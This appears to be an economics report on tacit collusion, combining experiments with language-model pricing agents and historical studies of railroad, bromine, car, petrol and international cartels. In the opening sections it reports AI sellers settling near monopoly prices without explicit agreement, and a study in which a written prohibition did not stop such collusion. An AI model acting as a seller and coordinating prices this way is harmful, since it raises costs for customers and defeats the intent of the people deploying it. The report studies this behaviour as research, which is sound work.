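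In the next table, 0% is the profit that sellers would earn in ordinary competition and 100% is what they would earn as a monopoly. A market counts as settled if prices changed in no more than five of the last 50 rounds.

| Sellers | Share of the possible gain from collusion | Average price | Markets that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | $1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | $2.29 | 19 |
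| Four DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | $2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | $1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | $1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | $2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | $1.55 | 3 |
| Two DeepSeek, two GPT | −11% | $1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 | 5 |

Sellers can earn low profits by pricing too high as well as by competing. In most of the all-GPT markets, prices drifted to between $2.80 and $3.20, far above the monopoly price of $2.05, and the sellers lost many of their customers. In four of the all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at $3.00, which every Gemini seller had charged in the first round, and the sellers earned less than half of what they would have earned by competing. These sellers described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

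### One unstable seller

Of the 120 markets without GPT-5-nano, 102 settled, compared with only 11 of the 100 that included it. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep nearly any market from settling, even when the other two ran on Gemini. Markets with only Gemini sellers almost always settled. With one GPT seller out of four, 5 of 20 markets settled.

The GPT sellers' written plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay close to their rivals' prices. They kept making small price adjustments, which the other sellers read as signals and responded to, and the GPT sellers then adjusted again. This movement came from a poor pricing rule and involved no collusive understanding, although on a price chart it could look like a cartel that kept breaking down and re-forming. Lee expects the ranking of the models to change as companies replace them, so the mechanism behind the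 price movements is more informative than which models produced them.

Markets that settled usually did so within the first 30 rounds and then remained stable. Sellers rarely retaliated, although standard theory holds that the threat of retaliation keeps prices high. When a rival undercut them after round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their own prices in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers 18% of the time. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek charged $1.79 on average and Gemini $1.85. DeepSeek captured 87% of the possible gain from collusion and Gemini 59%, even though Gemini's high opening price had kept prices high across the market.

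Such restraint may be easy to exploit. If all four sellers charge $2.05, one that cuts its price to $1.50 raises its profit per round from 0.20 to 0.34, and it would keep most of that gain if its rivals seldom responded. The high prices therefore lasted partly because the sellers stopped looking for more profitable ones. More capable software might exploit passive rivals, or it might learn to retaliate and sustain more durable collusion. Lee's experiment can't show which would happen, because it used only small models with little reasoning.

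### Does mixing models reduce collusion?

Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ, whereas Lee finds that mixed markets are not significantly less collusive on average. Much of the disagreement comes from how the sellers differed in each study. Keppo and colleagues mostly varied the sellers' goals and information. The price fell from 22% above the competitive level to 10% above it when one of two sellers was told to pursue only immediate profit, and to 7% above it when one seller had no access to the other's past prices. Lee gave every seller the same goal and information, and varied only the model.

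The two studies' results agree where their designs are most alike. When Keppo and colleagues paired their usual model with a version less than half its size, the price still settled 21% above the competitive level, although it took more than twice as long to do so. Lee also describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in which pairs of sellers chose quantities. Pairs running models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs running the same model.

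Lee's market with one seller of each kind is the best evidence that variety itself helps customers. Its sellers captured 2% of the possible gain, compared with an average of 40% in markets with four identical sellers. But the unstable GPT seller might explain much of the difference, and Lee did not test a market with only the other three models.

A lower price doesn't always mean less successful collusion. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged $2.31 on average, while a patient and an impatient one charged $2.00. The mixed pair's customers were better off, but its price was also closer to the monopoly price of $1.92, which maximises the sellers' joint profit. By the study's demand formula, sellers charging $2.00 would capture about 96% of the possible gain from collusion, compared with only about 14% at $2.31.

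The evidence on telling software not to collude is also mixed. When given this instruction, most of Keppo and colleagues' GPT-5-mini pairs charged about $1.04, which was far below the competitive price and barely above cost. However, Keppo and colleagues ran each of these tests only five times, and few companies would keep an instruction that made them give up nearly all their profit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that a written prohibition did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. Their sellers could divide two products between them, which may be harder to recognise as collusion than a high price.

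### Restraint on output and investment

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) reports an experiment in which language models acted as sellers, each choosing how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering its own costs. The sellers produced less than they would have in ordinary competition, which in some cases raised the price they all received to twice the competitive level. They did not hold back on investment, which mainly affected their own costs, and invested close to the most profitable amount.

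AI developers might likewise restrain prices while still racing to improve their models. The comparison is loose, though, because investment in this experiment lowered a seller's costs for only one round and so could not create a lasting lead. The rules also limited investment to a fifth of the seller's initial profit. None of these pricing experiments let sellers build up an advantage over many rounds, win a market outright or cause a disaster that hurt everyone, so they provide no direct evidence on whether developers could jointly slow down research.

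## Industries whose price wars have been measured

Economists who study real industries don't know firms' costs the way an experimenter does, so they have to infer collusion from movements in prices and sales that costs and demand don't explain. A few industries have records good enough for this.

### The railroads out of Chicago

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast in the 1880s, when American cartels were still legal. It set an official rate and allotted each railroad a share of the traffic, and newspapers printed its shipping figures every week. In another of his MIT lectures, Ellison (2022) explains that the cartel's manager, Albert Fink, had people count the grain cars leaving Chicago. The railroads could therefore see one another's output, but they had to guess whether a rival was secretly giving shippers discounts.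 This is the reverse of Green and Porter's model, in which firms see the price but not one another's output.

Ships on the Great Lakes were the cartel's competitive fringe. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) reports that the all-water route to New York was the cheapest but took about three weeks, compared with three days by rail, and that ice closed it from November to late April.

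Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, asked whether the railroads had followed one pricing rule throughout or switched between two. A low rate could mean weak demand or low costs as well as a price war, and the ice helped him to separate these. When the lakes opened, the railroads lost traffic to ships for reasons unrelated to their own pricing, so Porter could see how rates responded to traffic. The start of a price war changed the rate but not how much grain people wanted to move, so he could also see how traffic responded to rates. His pricing rule was, in outline,

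log of the rate = cost terms + β × I,

where I is 1 in a week of restraint and 0 in a week of war. Restraint then multiplies the rate by e^β.

Porter identified the weeks of war in two ways. Using newspaper reports of price wars, he estimated β at 0.38, which means restraint raised the rate by 46%. He then repeated the estimate without the reports, using a statistical method that sorts the weeks into the two groups that best fit the data. This gave a β of about 0.55, so restraint raised the rate by 72%. The second method explained 86% of the variation in rates, compared with 32% for the first. The average rate was about 28 cents per 100 pounds in weeks of restraint and 16 cents in weeks of war. At the start of one war, the rate fell from 35 cents to 16 in a week, too fast to be explained by a change in the cost of running trains.

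| Year | Weeks in the data | Weeks of restraint, from newspapers | Weeks of restraint, from Porter's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 1881 | 52 | 15 | 26 |
| 1882 | 52 | 48 | 41 |
| 1883 | 52 | 47 | 52 |
| 1884 | 52 | 22 | 33 |
| 1885 | 52 | 12 | 26 |
| 1886 | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| Total | 328 | 203 | 246 |

The statistical method assumes that random errors don't cluster around two values, because a single pricing rule with such errors would produce the same data. But Mariuzzo and Walsh found independent support for Porter's dates in an 1893 report to the US Senate, which recorded when the cartel departed from the rate recommended for all railroads. By that measure, the cartel kept to the rate in 251 weeks, close to Porter's 246.

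### What set off the railroads' wars

A cartel that kept collapsing and re-forming would also show two pricing rules. In *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, Ellison (1994) therefore tested whether the price wars followed apparent signs of cheating, as Green and Porter's theory predicts. He let the probability of a war depend on the previous week's events.

Ellison found that restraint had about a 97% chance of lasting another week and a war about a 93% chance, which implies roughly 38 weeks of restraint followed by 14 weeks of war, on average. He also resolved a puzzle in Porter's results. Porter had estimated that a 1% rise in the rate reduced the railroads' traffic by only 0.8%, in which case a cartel should have raised its rate further and earned more revenue for carrying less grain. Ellison estimated a reduction of 1.8% after allowing for the tendency of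 unusual demand in one week to continue into the next. If the railroads priced at cost during wars, their profit margin in weeks of restraint was about 85% of a monopolist's.

The evidence on what triggered the wars is weaker. A war was somewhat more likely after one railroad had carried an unusually large share of the grain, or after total traffic had been unexpectedly high, which could mean that secret discounts were attracting extra business. But these effects were barely significant, and too small to deter cheating. A railroad could have taken substantial business from its rivals while raising the chance of war by only a few percentage points. Fink may have been too slow to punish cheating, or he may have relied on signs that Ellison's measures capture poorly. With only 8 to 11 wars in the data, it is hard to tell.

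Mariuzzo and Walsh tested similar measures of market share and found no effect. In their estimates, unexpected rises in New York grain prices triggered instability. A typical surprise raised the chance of instability in the following week by about 3 percentage points, and by about 15 points over the long run. They read this as support for Green and Porter, because railroads that saw a boom but earned little from it might suspect their rivals of secret discounts. However, newspapers published New York grain prices, which should have helped railroads tell a change in demand from a secret discount, so the result fits the theory only loosely.

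They also found that, at the same level of demand, the railroads' margins were higher when demand was about to grow than when it was about to fall, as Haltiwanger and Harrington predicted. Both theories can be right about this cartel, since one concerns the start of price wars and the other concerns prices between wars.

Other explanations do not depend on a misread signal. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* finds that the cartel cut its official rate as the reopening of the lakes approached and when new firms entered. However, Mariuzzo and Walsh find that the number of railroads did not help to predict price wars. *The JEC Revisited* attributes the wars to the railroads' large debts, since firms under pressure from creditors may care less about future profits. An express-delivery cartel of the same period, whose members were all creditors, had no breakdowns.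 But these are only two cartels, and they may have differed in other ways.

On balance, the railroads fit Green and Porter's model better than any other single model. Their price wars began suddenly, lasted for weeks and ended with a return to high rates. But nobody cheats in that model, and Ellison found signs that some railroads did, in periods when traffic was suspiciously high. The cartel may have used price wars as the model describes and still failed to deter some members from cheating, which is closer to Stigler's theory.

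### Price wars as bargaining in the bromine industry

Documents can show why a price war started when prices alone cannot. For *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, Levenstein (1996) read the agreements, letters and internal memos of firms that made bromine, a chemical then used in medicines. American and European producers colluded for most of the years from 1885 to 1914, dividing up markets and pooling output. Levenstein calculates in a supplement to a later article, *Price Wars and the Stability of Collusion* (1997), that the inflation-adjusted price of potassium bromide was 21% higher under the American producers' first pool than in the five years before it.

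Six price wars interrupted the collusion. Levenstein attributes two of them mainly to monitoring problems, as in Green and Porter's model, and four to bargaining.

| Years | Length in weeks | Total fall in price | How the war began | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1886–87 | 22 | 6% | German firms cut prices to force American firms out of Europe | Bargaining |
| 1888 | 12 | 4% | German firms believed that American firms were exporting to Europe | Monitoring |
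| 1891–92 | 82 | 39% | The pool's agreement expired and its members disputed new terms | Bargaining |
| 1902 | 6 | 43% | Dow, an American newcomer, signed with distributors outside the pool | Monitoring |
| 1903 | 21 | 0% | Dow tried to raise its price and the pool's distributors refused | Bargaining |
| 1905–08 | 201 | 57% | German firms retaliated when Dow entered Europe | Bargaining |

In a bargaining war, a firm openly breaks the agreement because it wants a larger share under the next one. If it has found a cheaper way to produce, its rivals have no reason to take its word for that, but it can convince them by selling for a long time at a price that would ruin a high-cost firm.

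Before its last price war, Dow had adopted mass production, but its German rivals doubted that its costs were as low as it claimed. They halved the price when Dow began selling in Europe. Dow kept selling at low prices for nearly four years, and the firms eventually reached a stable agreement that divided the market along national lines.

Levenstein describes the monitoring wars as short and mild. By her figures, they lasted nine weeks on average, compared with 82 for the bargaining wars. The evidence that they were mild is weaker, because the price fell by 43% in the monitoring war of 1902 and did not fall at all in the bargaining war of 1903. Six wars are also too few for a reliable comparison, and a war can have more than one cause.

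The letters confirm one part of the standard theory. Firms explicitly threatened each other with price wars, and the threats influenced their decisions to cooperate. But most of the actual price wars were not punishments for suspected cheating. As the cartel gained experience, it collected more information and found cheaper ways to punish its members, so it needed price wars less.

Unlike Porter, Levenstein groups the railroad price wars of the 1880s with those in industries where firms really did cheat in secret and collusion collapsed because firms struggling to survive cared too little about later profits. She also points out that Porter's kind of evidence can't easily rule out this explanation.

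### The car price war of 1955

American carmakers built 7.9 million cars in the 1955 model year, 40% more than the average of the years before and after. Quality-adjusted prices fell 2.5% that year and rose 6.3% the next. Incomes grew only slightly, so demand could not easily explain a boom of this size. In *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry*, Bresnahan (1987) tested whether the carmakers had stopped colluding for a year.

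He did not know the carmakers' costs, so he looked at which company made the closest substitute for each car. If Ford and Chrysler sell very similar models and compete, neither can charge much more than cost. If they collude, a car's price depends little on whether its closest substitute comes from a rival or from the same company. Competition should therefore lower prices most among smaller cars, where several companies had similar models, and least among large cars, most of which General Motors made.

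Bresnahan fitted this model to the prices and sales of about 80 cars a year, once assuming collusion and once assuming competition. He also fitted two simpler models as a check. He could reject every model except the collusive one for 1954 and 1956, and every model except the competitive one for 1955. The estimates of buyers' tastes and of costs also stayed fairly similar from year to year if he assumed that only the carmakers' conduct had changed, but varied widely if he assumed it had not.

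Bresnahan calculated that the companies would have sold 7.1 million cars in 1955 if they had gone on colluding, so the price war accounts for just over a third of that year's increase in sales. The five largest carmakers' reported profits rose by about three-quarters during the supposed price war, but Bresnahan warns against reading this as a sign of weak competition. Accountants spread the cost of factories and new designs evenly over many years, so any year with high sales looks profitable, whatever the margin on each car.

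Bresnahan's test has weaknesses. It uses list prices, which leave out dealers' discounts, and assumes that each car competes only with the models just above and below it in quality. Rapson (2009), in *Tacit collusion in the 1950's automobile industry?*, rebuilt the data and used a model in which buyers switch between cars more freely. A University of British Columbia course blog, *The 1955 automobile price war?*, concludes from Rapson's results that some of Bresnahan's assumptions may not hold.

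Even if Bresnahan is right about what changed, his test does not explain why. Two theories fit the 1955 price war, and a single war in yearly data is not enough to choose between them. Rotemberg and Saloner cited it as evidence for their theory that colluding firms lower prices in booms, and demand was strong that year. In Green and Porter's model, a price war can follow a disappointing year, and production had dropped by 10% in 1954.

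### Petrol prices that rise and fall every week

Researchers have found the clearest Edgeworth cycles at petrol stations. According to Ellison, Michael Noel collected prices from 14 stations in Toronto, which his girlfriend recorded on her way to and from work. Prices jumped and then slid back down over about a week. The wholesale price did not follow this pattern, so costs could not explain the cycle. Some Canadian cities have these cycles and others do not, and Ellison does not know why.

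Before 2001, BP usually started each petrol price cycle in Perth, Australia, by raising its price around midday. Caltex followed within two or three hours, and Shell about an hour later. The authorities thought the cycles hurt customers and tried to stop them with a law that, from 2001, required each station to report its price by 2 p.m. and charge it for the whole of the next day. A station that raised its price first then risked selling almost nothing for a day.

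Zhongmin Wang compared prices before and after the rule. The cycles disappeared but returned within three or four months, and average margins did not fall. BP had led every increase before the rule, but now BP and Caltex each started about 40% of them. Wang found that their behaviour was consistent with each company deciding independently and at random whether to go first, as Maskin and Tirole's model predicts at the bottom of a cycle.

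Perth's later history looks much more like collusion. In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) studied every station's prices over 15 years and found that pricing changed gradually over about three years. The leading companies used price increases and experiments to create simple reference points for the others to follow. By the end, prices jumped every Thursday and then fell by two cents a litre each day. Rahman (2016), in a conference discussion of the study, notes that margins grew by as much as 75%. Higher running costs might explain some of that increase, but not why stations across the city raised prices on the same day of the week.

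Prices rose and fell in cycles both before and after this change. Maskin and Tirole's competitive undercutting fits the earlier cycles reasonably well, while the later ones followed a shared schedule, backed by the threat of price wars. The regularity of the pattern and the size of the margins distinguish the two periods better than the shape of the cycle. Perth also shows how firms can begin to collude without talking, which the standard theory does not explain. The firms there needed years of daily practice and a government website that showed everyone's prices.

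Petrol companies have also bargained through prices. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes sellers who used prices on a shared data platform to make offers and counteroffers over how to divide profits. They tried several forms of price war over three years before they settled on a stable arrangement. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports that retailers in Melbourne did this without speaking to one another. By comparison, Australian petrol cartels of the 1990s needed 40 to 45 phone calls to arrange a price increase.

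Taking data away from firms does not necessarily restore competition. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied an Australian petrol market where margins rose after one company lost access to detailed data on its rivals' prices following a competition case. A company that can't see its rivals' prices can't respond to them quickly, so they know it won't match a small cut at once.

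Prices can rise without collusion when some sellers respond slowly to their rivals. Ellison describes a study by Brown and MacKay of five websites that sell allergy medicine. The cheapest changed each price nearly twice a day. Two others changed theirs only occasionally, at the weekend, and charged about 30% more. A slow seller expects a faster rival to undercut any price it sets. If it sets a high price, the rival can charge more too, and the slow seller still keeps the customers who don't compare websites.

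### What made these wars measurable

The four industries differ from one another, but most of them share features that make price wars easier to recognise.

| Industry | Product | What rivals could see | Technical change in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | The same service | Official rates and shipments, but not discounts | Little |
| Bromine | The same chemical | Market prices, but not always who sold where | Little until Dow adopted mass production |
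| Cars | Models of differing quality | List prices | New models, but fixed for each model year |
| Petrol | Nearly the same fuel | Every station's price | Almost none |

Researchers can compare prices directly when a product is standard. Cars were the exception, so Bresnahan first had to build a model of their quality, which is the part of his work most open to challenge. A study of AI prices would also need a model of quality, and building one would be further complicated because buyers disagree about which AI model is better for which task.

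Visible prices help firms as well as researchers. Private discounts by AI developers would be harder to detect than those by the railroads, because rivals can't count a data centre's sales from outside the way Fink's employees counted grain cars.

Slow technical change matters most, because it let Porter treat a halved freight rate as a price war when the cost of carrying grain had hardly moved. AI costs change too fast for the same inference to be safe. Of the wars described here, Dow's fight with the German producers has most in common with AI, because a newcomer with better technology upset an existing arrangement. It was the longest of the six bromine wars, and ended only after the established firms accepted that Dow's costs were lower.

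## How long cartels last and what ends them

Researchers studied the railroads, bromine, cars and petrol partly because those industries left unusually good records, so they may not be typical. Studies that cover many cartels give less detail about each one but a better idea of how long cartels usually last and why they end.

### Lifespans

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) compared the results of many such studies. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) added 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The typical lifespan in the samples below is between five and ten years.

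| Cartels | Legal status | Average lifespan in years |
|---|---|---|
| International, 1888–1984 | Mostly legal | 7.3 |
| International, 1920–1939 | Mostly legal | 8.3 |
| American export associations, 1918–1965 | Legal | 5.3 (median) |
| Japanese export cartels, 1967–1972 | Legal, with government support | 10 |
| American price-fixing cases, 1950–1969 | Prosecuted | 7.5 |
| American price-fixing cases, 1955–1997 | Prosecuted | 5.4 |
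| International, convicted since 1990 | Prosecuted | 8.1 |

Cartel durations vary widely around these averages. Of the 81 recent cartels, almost 10% lasted two years or less and 23% lasted more than ten. An attempt to fix the price of aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, collapsed within 11 months because one producer charged much less than the target price. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted about a century before its first breakdown. A few long-lived cartels can raise the average well above the typical duration. Connor (2011), for example, found a mean of 82 months but a median of 57.

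Average duration also depends on which cartels a researcher counts. In the 1920–1939 sample, 28 cartels ended before the Second World War, after 3.7 years on average. The other 43 had lasted about 11 years on average when the war interrupted them. Leaving them out would make cartels look much shorter-lived than they were.

Many cartels also re-form after breaking down, a pattern that Levenstein and Suslow consider one of the best-established facts about cartels. Aluminium producers formed six cartels between 1901 and 1931, none of which lasted more than five years. Successive copper cartels lasted 2, 4, 6, 4 and 19 years. This may mean that the producers got better at colluding, though sugar cartels showed no such trend.

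The pattern is what an unstable oligopoly should produce, but a list of dates can't show whether an industry had several short cartels or one long cartel with price wars. Sometimes even the members don't know. Producers of organic peroxides, which are used to make plastics, later disagreed about whether a quarrel around 1992 had ended their cartel or only made it work badly for a while.

### What ends them

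Cheating dominates the theory of collusion, but it is seldom the main reason that a cartel ends.

| Main cause | 71 international cartels, 1920–1939 | 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries | 81 cartels convicted since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 24%, including disputes over terms | Under 10% | 7% |
| Failure to agree on terms | Counted with cheating | About 25% | Not counted separately |
| Entry or growth of outside sellers | 16% | Just over a third | 9% |
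| War or another outside shock | 42% | 15% | – |
| Action by competition authorities | 18% | Just over 10% | 60% |
| A member's confession in return for amnesty | – | – | 21% |

The authorities' large share in the last column is partly due to Levenstein and Suslow's sample, which contains only convicted cartels. An ending recorded as legal can also have an economic cause. Shell reported a wax cartel to the European Commission in March 2005, a month after the members met in Hamburg and failed to agree on prices.

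OPEC, a group of oil-exporting countries founded in 1960, has had price wars over cheating, the entry of new producers and the terms of its agreements. Levenstein and Suslow leave it out of their samples because governments care about economic stability and political influence as well as profit, but its members still have to agree on quotas and keep to them. In the early 1980s, several members sold more than their quotas while Saudi Arabia cut its own output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to less than 3 million by mid-1985. Saudi Arabia then gave up and raised production. The price of oil fell by more than half in 1986, and the members agreed on new quotas at the end of that year.

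In 2014 the main threat to OPEC came from American shale producers, who were outside the group. OPEC chose not to support the price by cutting output, and the price fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016. In late 2016, OPEC agreed on cuts with Russia and several other outsiders. This larger group split in March 2020, when the pandemic was reducing demand and Russia refused to cut further. Saudi Arabia responded by raising output and offering discounts. About five weeks later, the group agreed to cut output by nearly 10 million barrels a day.

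The causes overlapped, since growing supply from outside OPEC had also weakened the cartel before 1986. But restraint returned each time, after anywhere from five weeks to two years. The governments restored it by negotiating openly, which is generally illegal for companies.

### Alternatives to a price war

In Green and Porter's theory, firms deter cheating by threatening a price war, but durable cartels more often look for a cheaper response. In the late 1920s, American sugar refiners set up a trade association, the Sugar Institute, and met weekly. David Genesove and Wallace Mullin (2001), cited by Levenstein and Suslow, wrote that the institute "served as a court in which an accused firm might prove its innocence". When refiners found new ways to cheat, the institute added new rules. Outside the South, refiners either ignored violations or matched them, and did not return to full competition.

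The 81 recent cartels also tried to avoid price wars. About 80% of them exchanged information on sales, production or prices, and a third had rules for compensating members that sold less than their share. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that ended the year well over its quota had to buy vitamins from the others.

Levenstein and Suslow estimated a cartel's chance of breaking up in any given year without an investigation by the authorities. Cartels with a compensation scheme were about one-seventh as likely to break up as otherwise similar cartels without one. Cartels that had punished a member for cheating were about four times as likely to break up as those that had not.

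This doesn't prove that punishment destroys cartels. Members probably punish each other more when the cartel is already in trouble, and the data show only whether a cartel ever punished its members, not when. Compensation is hard to assess for a similar reason. The economist Jun Zhou studied 135 cartels discovered by the European Commission and at first found no significant link between a cartel's lifespan and whether its members exchanged information and made transfers based on it. After correcting for the fact that cartels choose whether to adopt these practices, Zhou found evidence that they prolong collusion.

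The number of members in a cartel had no measurable effect on break-ups, although the basic theory's condition, δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, implies that larger groups are less stable. The 81 cartels had 7.4 members on average, and one had 35. Many of the larger groups relied on a trade association. Cartels that did so were about one-fifth as likely as others to collapse on their own, but the authorities were about 2.5 times as likely to break them up.

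A cartel was about 3.4 times as likely to break up if at least one member earned too little to cover its interest payments, which fits Fershtman and Pakes's theory. Changes in market interest rates had no measurable effect. An understanding among AI developers might therefore depend less on interest rates than on whether the financially weakest developer could pay its bills.

Large customers often accept collusion among their suppliers if they get better terms than their own competitors, although Stigler expected large customers to undermine it. In the Netherlands, large road builders colluded with the suppliers of bitumen, a material for road surfaces, to get bigger rebates than smaller builders got.

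### The cartels that nobody caught

Most of what economists know about illegal cartels comes from those that authorities discovered, and researchers have disagreed about how this distorts estimates of how long cartels last. Some argue that undiscovered cartels last longer because nobody stops them. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that undiscovered cartels are shorter-lived, because a cartel that collapses within months may never attract attention.

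Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us...*, worked out when each view is right. In their model, a cartel collapses with probability k each year. If it doesn't collapse, the authorities discover it with probability q. The average lifespan is then

1 / (k + q − kq).

If k and q are the same for every cartel, the authorities catch a representative sample, so discovered cartels last exactly as long on average as all cartels do. This holds even though discovery shortens a cartel's life.

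We can't tell from lifespans alone how often cartels collapse and how often authorities discover them. A 5% annual chance of collapse and a 12.6% annual chance of discovery give an average lifespan of 5.9 years, but so do annual chances of 12% and 5.7%. Many researchers have assumed that authorities catch about 15% of cartels each year, but Harrington and Wei point out that the studies behind this figure estimated the chance that a cartel ends for any reason.

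If cartels differ, the bias can be upward or downward. The table gives two invented examples. In the first, half the cartels are fragile, half are sturdy, and all have a 10% chance of being discovered each year. In the second, half are careless, half are careful, and all have a 10% chance of collapsing each year. In both, the authorities never discover a cartel after it has collapsed.

| How the two halves differ | True average lifespan | Average lifespan of discovered cartels |
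|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of collapse is 50% or 5% | 4.4 years | 6.3 years |
| Yearly chance of discovery is 30% or 2% | 5.6 years | 3.7 years |

Data on discovered cartels can overstate how long cartels last if most fragile ones collapse before the authorities find them, or understate it if the authorities mostly catch careless ones. Harrington and Wei conclude from the data that the overall bias is modest. They estimate that a cartel has a 17% chance of ending each year, which implies an average lifespan of about six years.

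Legal cartels provide another check because their members have less reason to hide. In *Cartels Uncovered*, Hyytinen, Steen and Toivanen (2018) studied Finnish manufacturing from 1951 to 1990, when cartels were legal. They often couldn't tell whether an industry had a cartel in a given year, so they used a statistical model that allows for unobserved cartels. They estimate that cartels tended to persist once formed, and that almost every industry had one by the end of the period. Finland is a small economy and may not be typical, but these estimates are hard to reconcile with the view that cheating soon destroys most cartels.

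### Shipping under legal protection

Shipping conferences, which are cartels of shipping lines, show how long collusion can last when the law allows it. They first formed in the 1870s. American law has exempted them from most antitrust rules since 1916, and the European Union did so until 2008. The three conferences in Levenstein and Suslow's case studies lasted 50 to 54 years.

The merchant shipping cartels, known as conferences, still had to deal with newcomers. Fiona Scott Morton studied 47 attempts by outsiders to enter routes the cartels controlled. The cartels let some in peacefully and started price wars against others, especially small and financially weak ones. A typical war lasted about three months and halved shipping prices to the ports the newcomer served. Scott Morton and Joel Podolny found that British shipowners were more willing to accept an entrant whose owner had high social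 status.

Defenders of shipping conferences have argued that the industry has an empty core, meaning that no arrangement is stable without a cartel. William Sjostrom and Craig Pirrong each tested this argument with shipping data and read their results as supporting it. But other evidence suggests that conferences did more than stabilise the market. Levenstein and Suslow report that conference prices were close to the level a monopolist would choose. Pedro Marin and Richard Sicotte found that contracts rewarding customers for using only conference ships benefited the shipping lines at the customers' expense. An empty core might explain why shipping lines need some kind of agreement, but not why it should give them nearly a monopolist's profit.

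Evidence from a wider range of industries is also inconclusive. From 1933 to 1935, the American government let hundreds of industries adopt codes that limited competition. George Bittlingmayer argued that the codes raised output, as would be expected if competition had been unstable in many of these industries. Jason Taylor re-examined the evidence and attributed the increase to government spending.

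### Rewards for confessing

In 1993, the US Department of Justice began offering automatic amnesty from fines and prison to the first cartel member that confesses before an investigation starts. Applications rose from about one a year to about two a month. The European Commission introduced a similar policy in 1996 and strengthened it in 2002. These leniency programmes give each member a reason to confess before another does.

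Cartels became much less secure after these changes. Levenstein and Suslow found that, with other differences held constant, a cartel was about four times as likely to end in any given year after 1995 as before. This was true both of cartels that investigators broke up and of those that ended for other reasons, including a member's confession. But authorities also put more resources into international cases at about the same time, so leniency may not explain the whole increase.

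Nathan Miller (2009) studied how many cartels American authorities discovered over 20 years. Discoveries rose soon after the 1993 leniency reform and later fell below their earlier level. He concluded that leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. The later fall could also mean that the remaining cartels had learned to hide better, although that would not explain the earlier rise.

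The lifespans of discovered cartels are a poor guide to whether leniency programmes work. Harrington and Chang (2009) explain in *Birth and Death of Cartels* that researchers see only the cartels that are discovered, and that leniency can change both how many cartels form and how many get caught. A successful programme may break up the weakest cartels at once. The cartels discovered over the next few years will then be unusually durable, so the average lifespan of discovered cartels will rise even though collusion has become harder. In Levenstein and Suslow's sample, cartels that ended through an amnesty application had lasted 10.3 years on average, longer than those that ended in any other way.

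Companies also choose which cartels to report. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc gave evidence about its cartel in methionine, an animal-feed additive, but not about its cartel in the chemical methylglucamine. The methionine cartel no longer had much effect on prices, while the two members of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the whole world market. Leniency may therefore end failing cartels more often than it breaks up profitable ones. Amnesty is also rarely complete, since customers can still sue for damages. Giancarlo Spagnolo has shown that partial amnesty can in theory make collusion easier to sustain.

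Companies continue to use leniency programmes. The OECD (2025) counted 383 leniency applications in 2023, the most since 2016. However, only 11% of the 2025 enforcement actions covered by the *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) began with an applicant for immunity or leniency, though those actions include cases unrelated to cartels.

Leniency works best against explicit agreements, because a company can hand over emails or describe meetings. It is much less effective against tacit collusion, which may leave a company with nothing to confess.

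### When products change quickly

The makers of DRAM, the main type of computer memory chip, colluded in an industry with rapid technical change and very expensive factories. Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices between 1999 and 2002 and paid more than $700 million in fines. During the price-fixing, the industry began moving to a faster type of chip, and prices fell steeply in 2001.

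In a lawsuit that Levenstein and Suslow cite, customers alleged that Samsung told its sales staff to collect and share information about customers and competitors, advising them "As You Give, So Shall You Receive". They also alleged that some of the companies set up an email list because they found it tiresome to contact each other individually. In 2002, the founder of the computer maker Dell complained publicly of "cartel-like behavior", and his company looked for more suppliers.

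The DRAM cartel shows that rapid innovation doesn't always prevent collusion. Common technical standards probably helped, because they made one company's memory chips a close substitute for another's, even when a new generation came out. The companies could keep comparing prices without agreeing on how much better one product was, which would be harder for AI developers.

Innovation is more dangerous to a cartel when it favours one seller or an outsider. The methionine cartel lost control of the market because Monsanto refused to join and was growing quickly with a new liquid version of the product. Outsiders can also win customers without a better product. Chinese producers' share of the world market for vitamin B6 rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel decided to disband in 1994.

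Frequent new products also give colluding firms more occasions to disagree. Suppose a cartel has to renegotiate its terms with every product generation, and each negotiation has a 10% chance of failing. The cartel then lasts ten generations on average. That is 30 years if a generation lasts three years, but only two and a half years if it lasts three months. Frequent negotiation can also strengthen a cartel, as the sugar refiners' weekly meetings suggest, but AI developers could not legally hold such meetings about prices.

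Rapid growth in demand may also make collusion harder. George Symeonidis found that collusion was more common in British industries with moderate growth than in those growing or shrinking rapidly. He suggests that very fast growth creates uncertainty and attracts new firms, which can outweigh the prospect of larger future profits.

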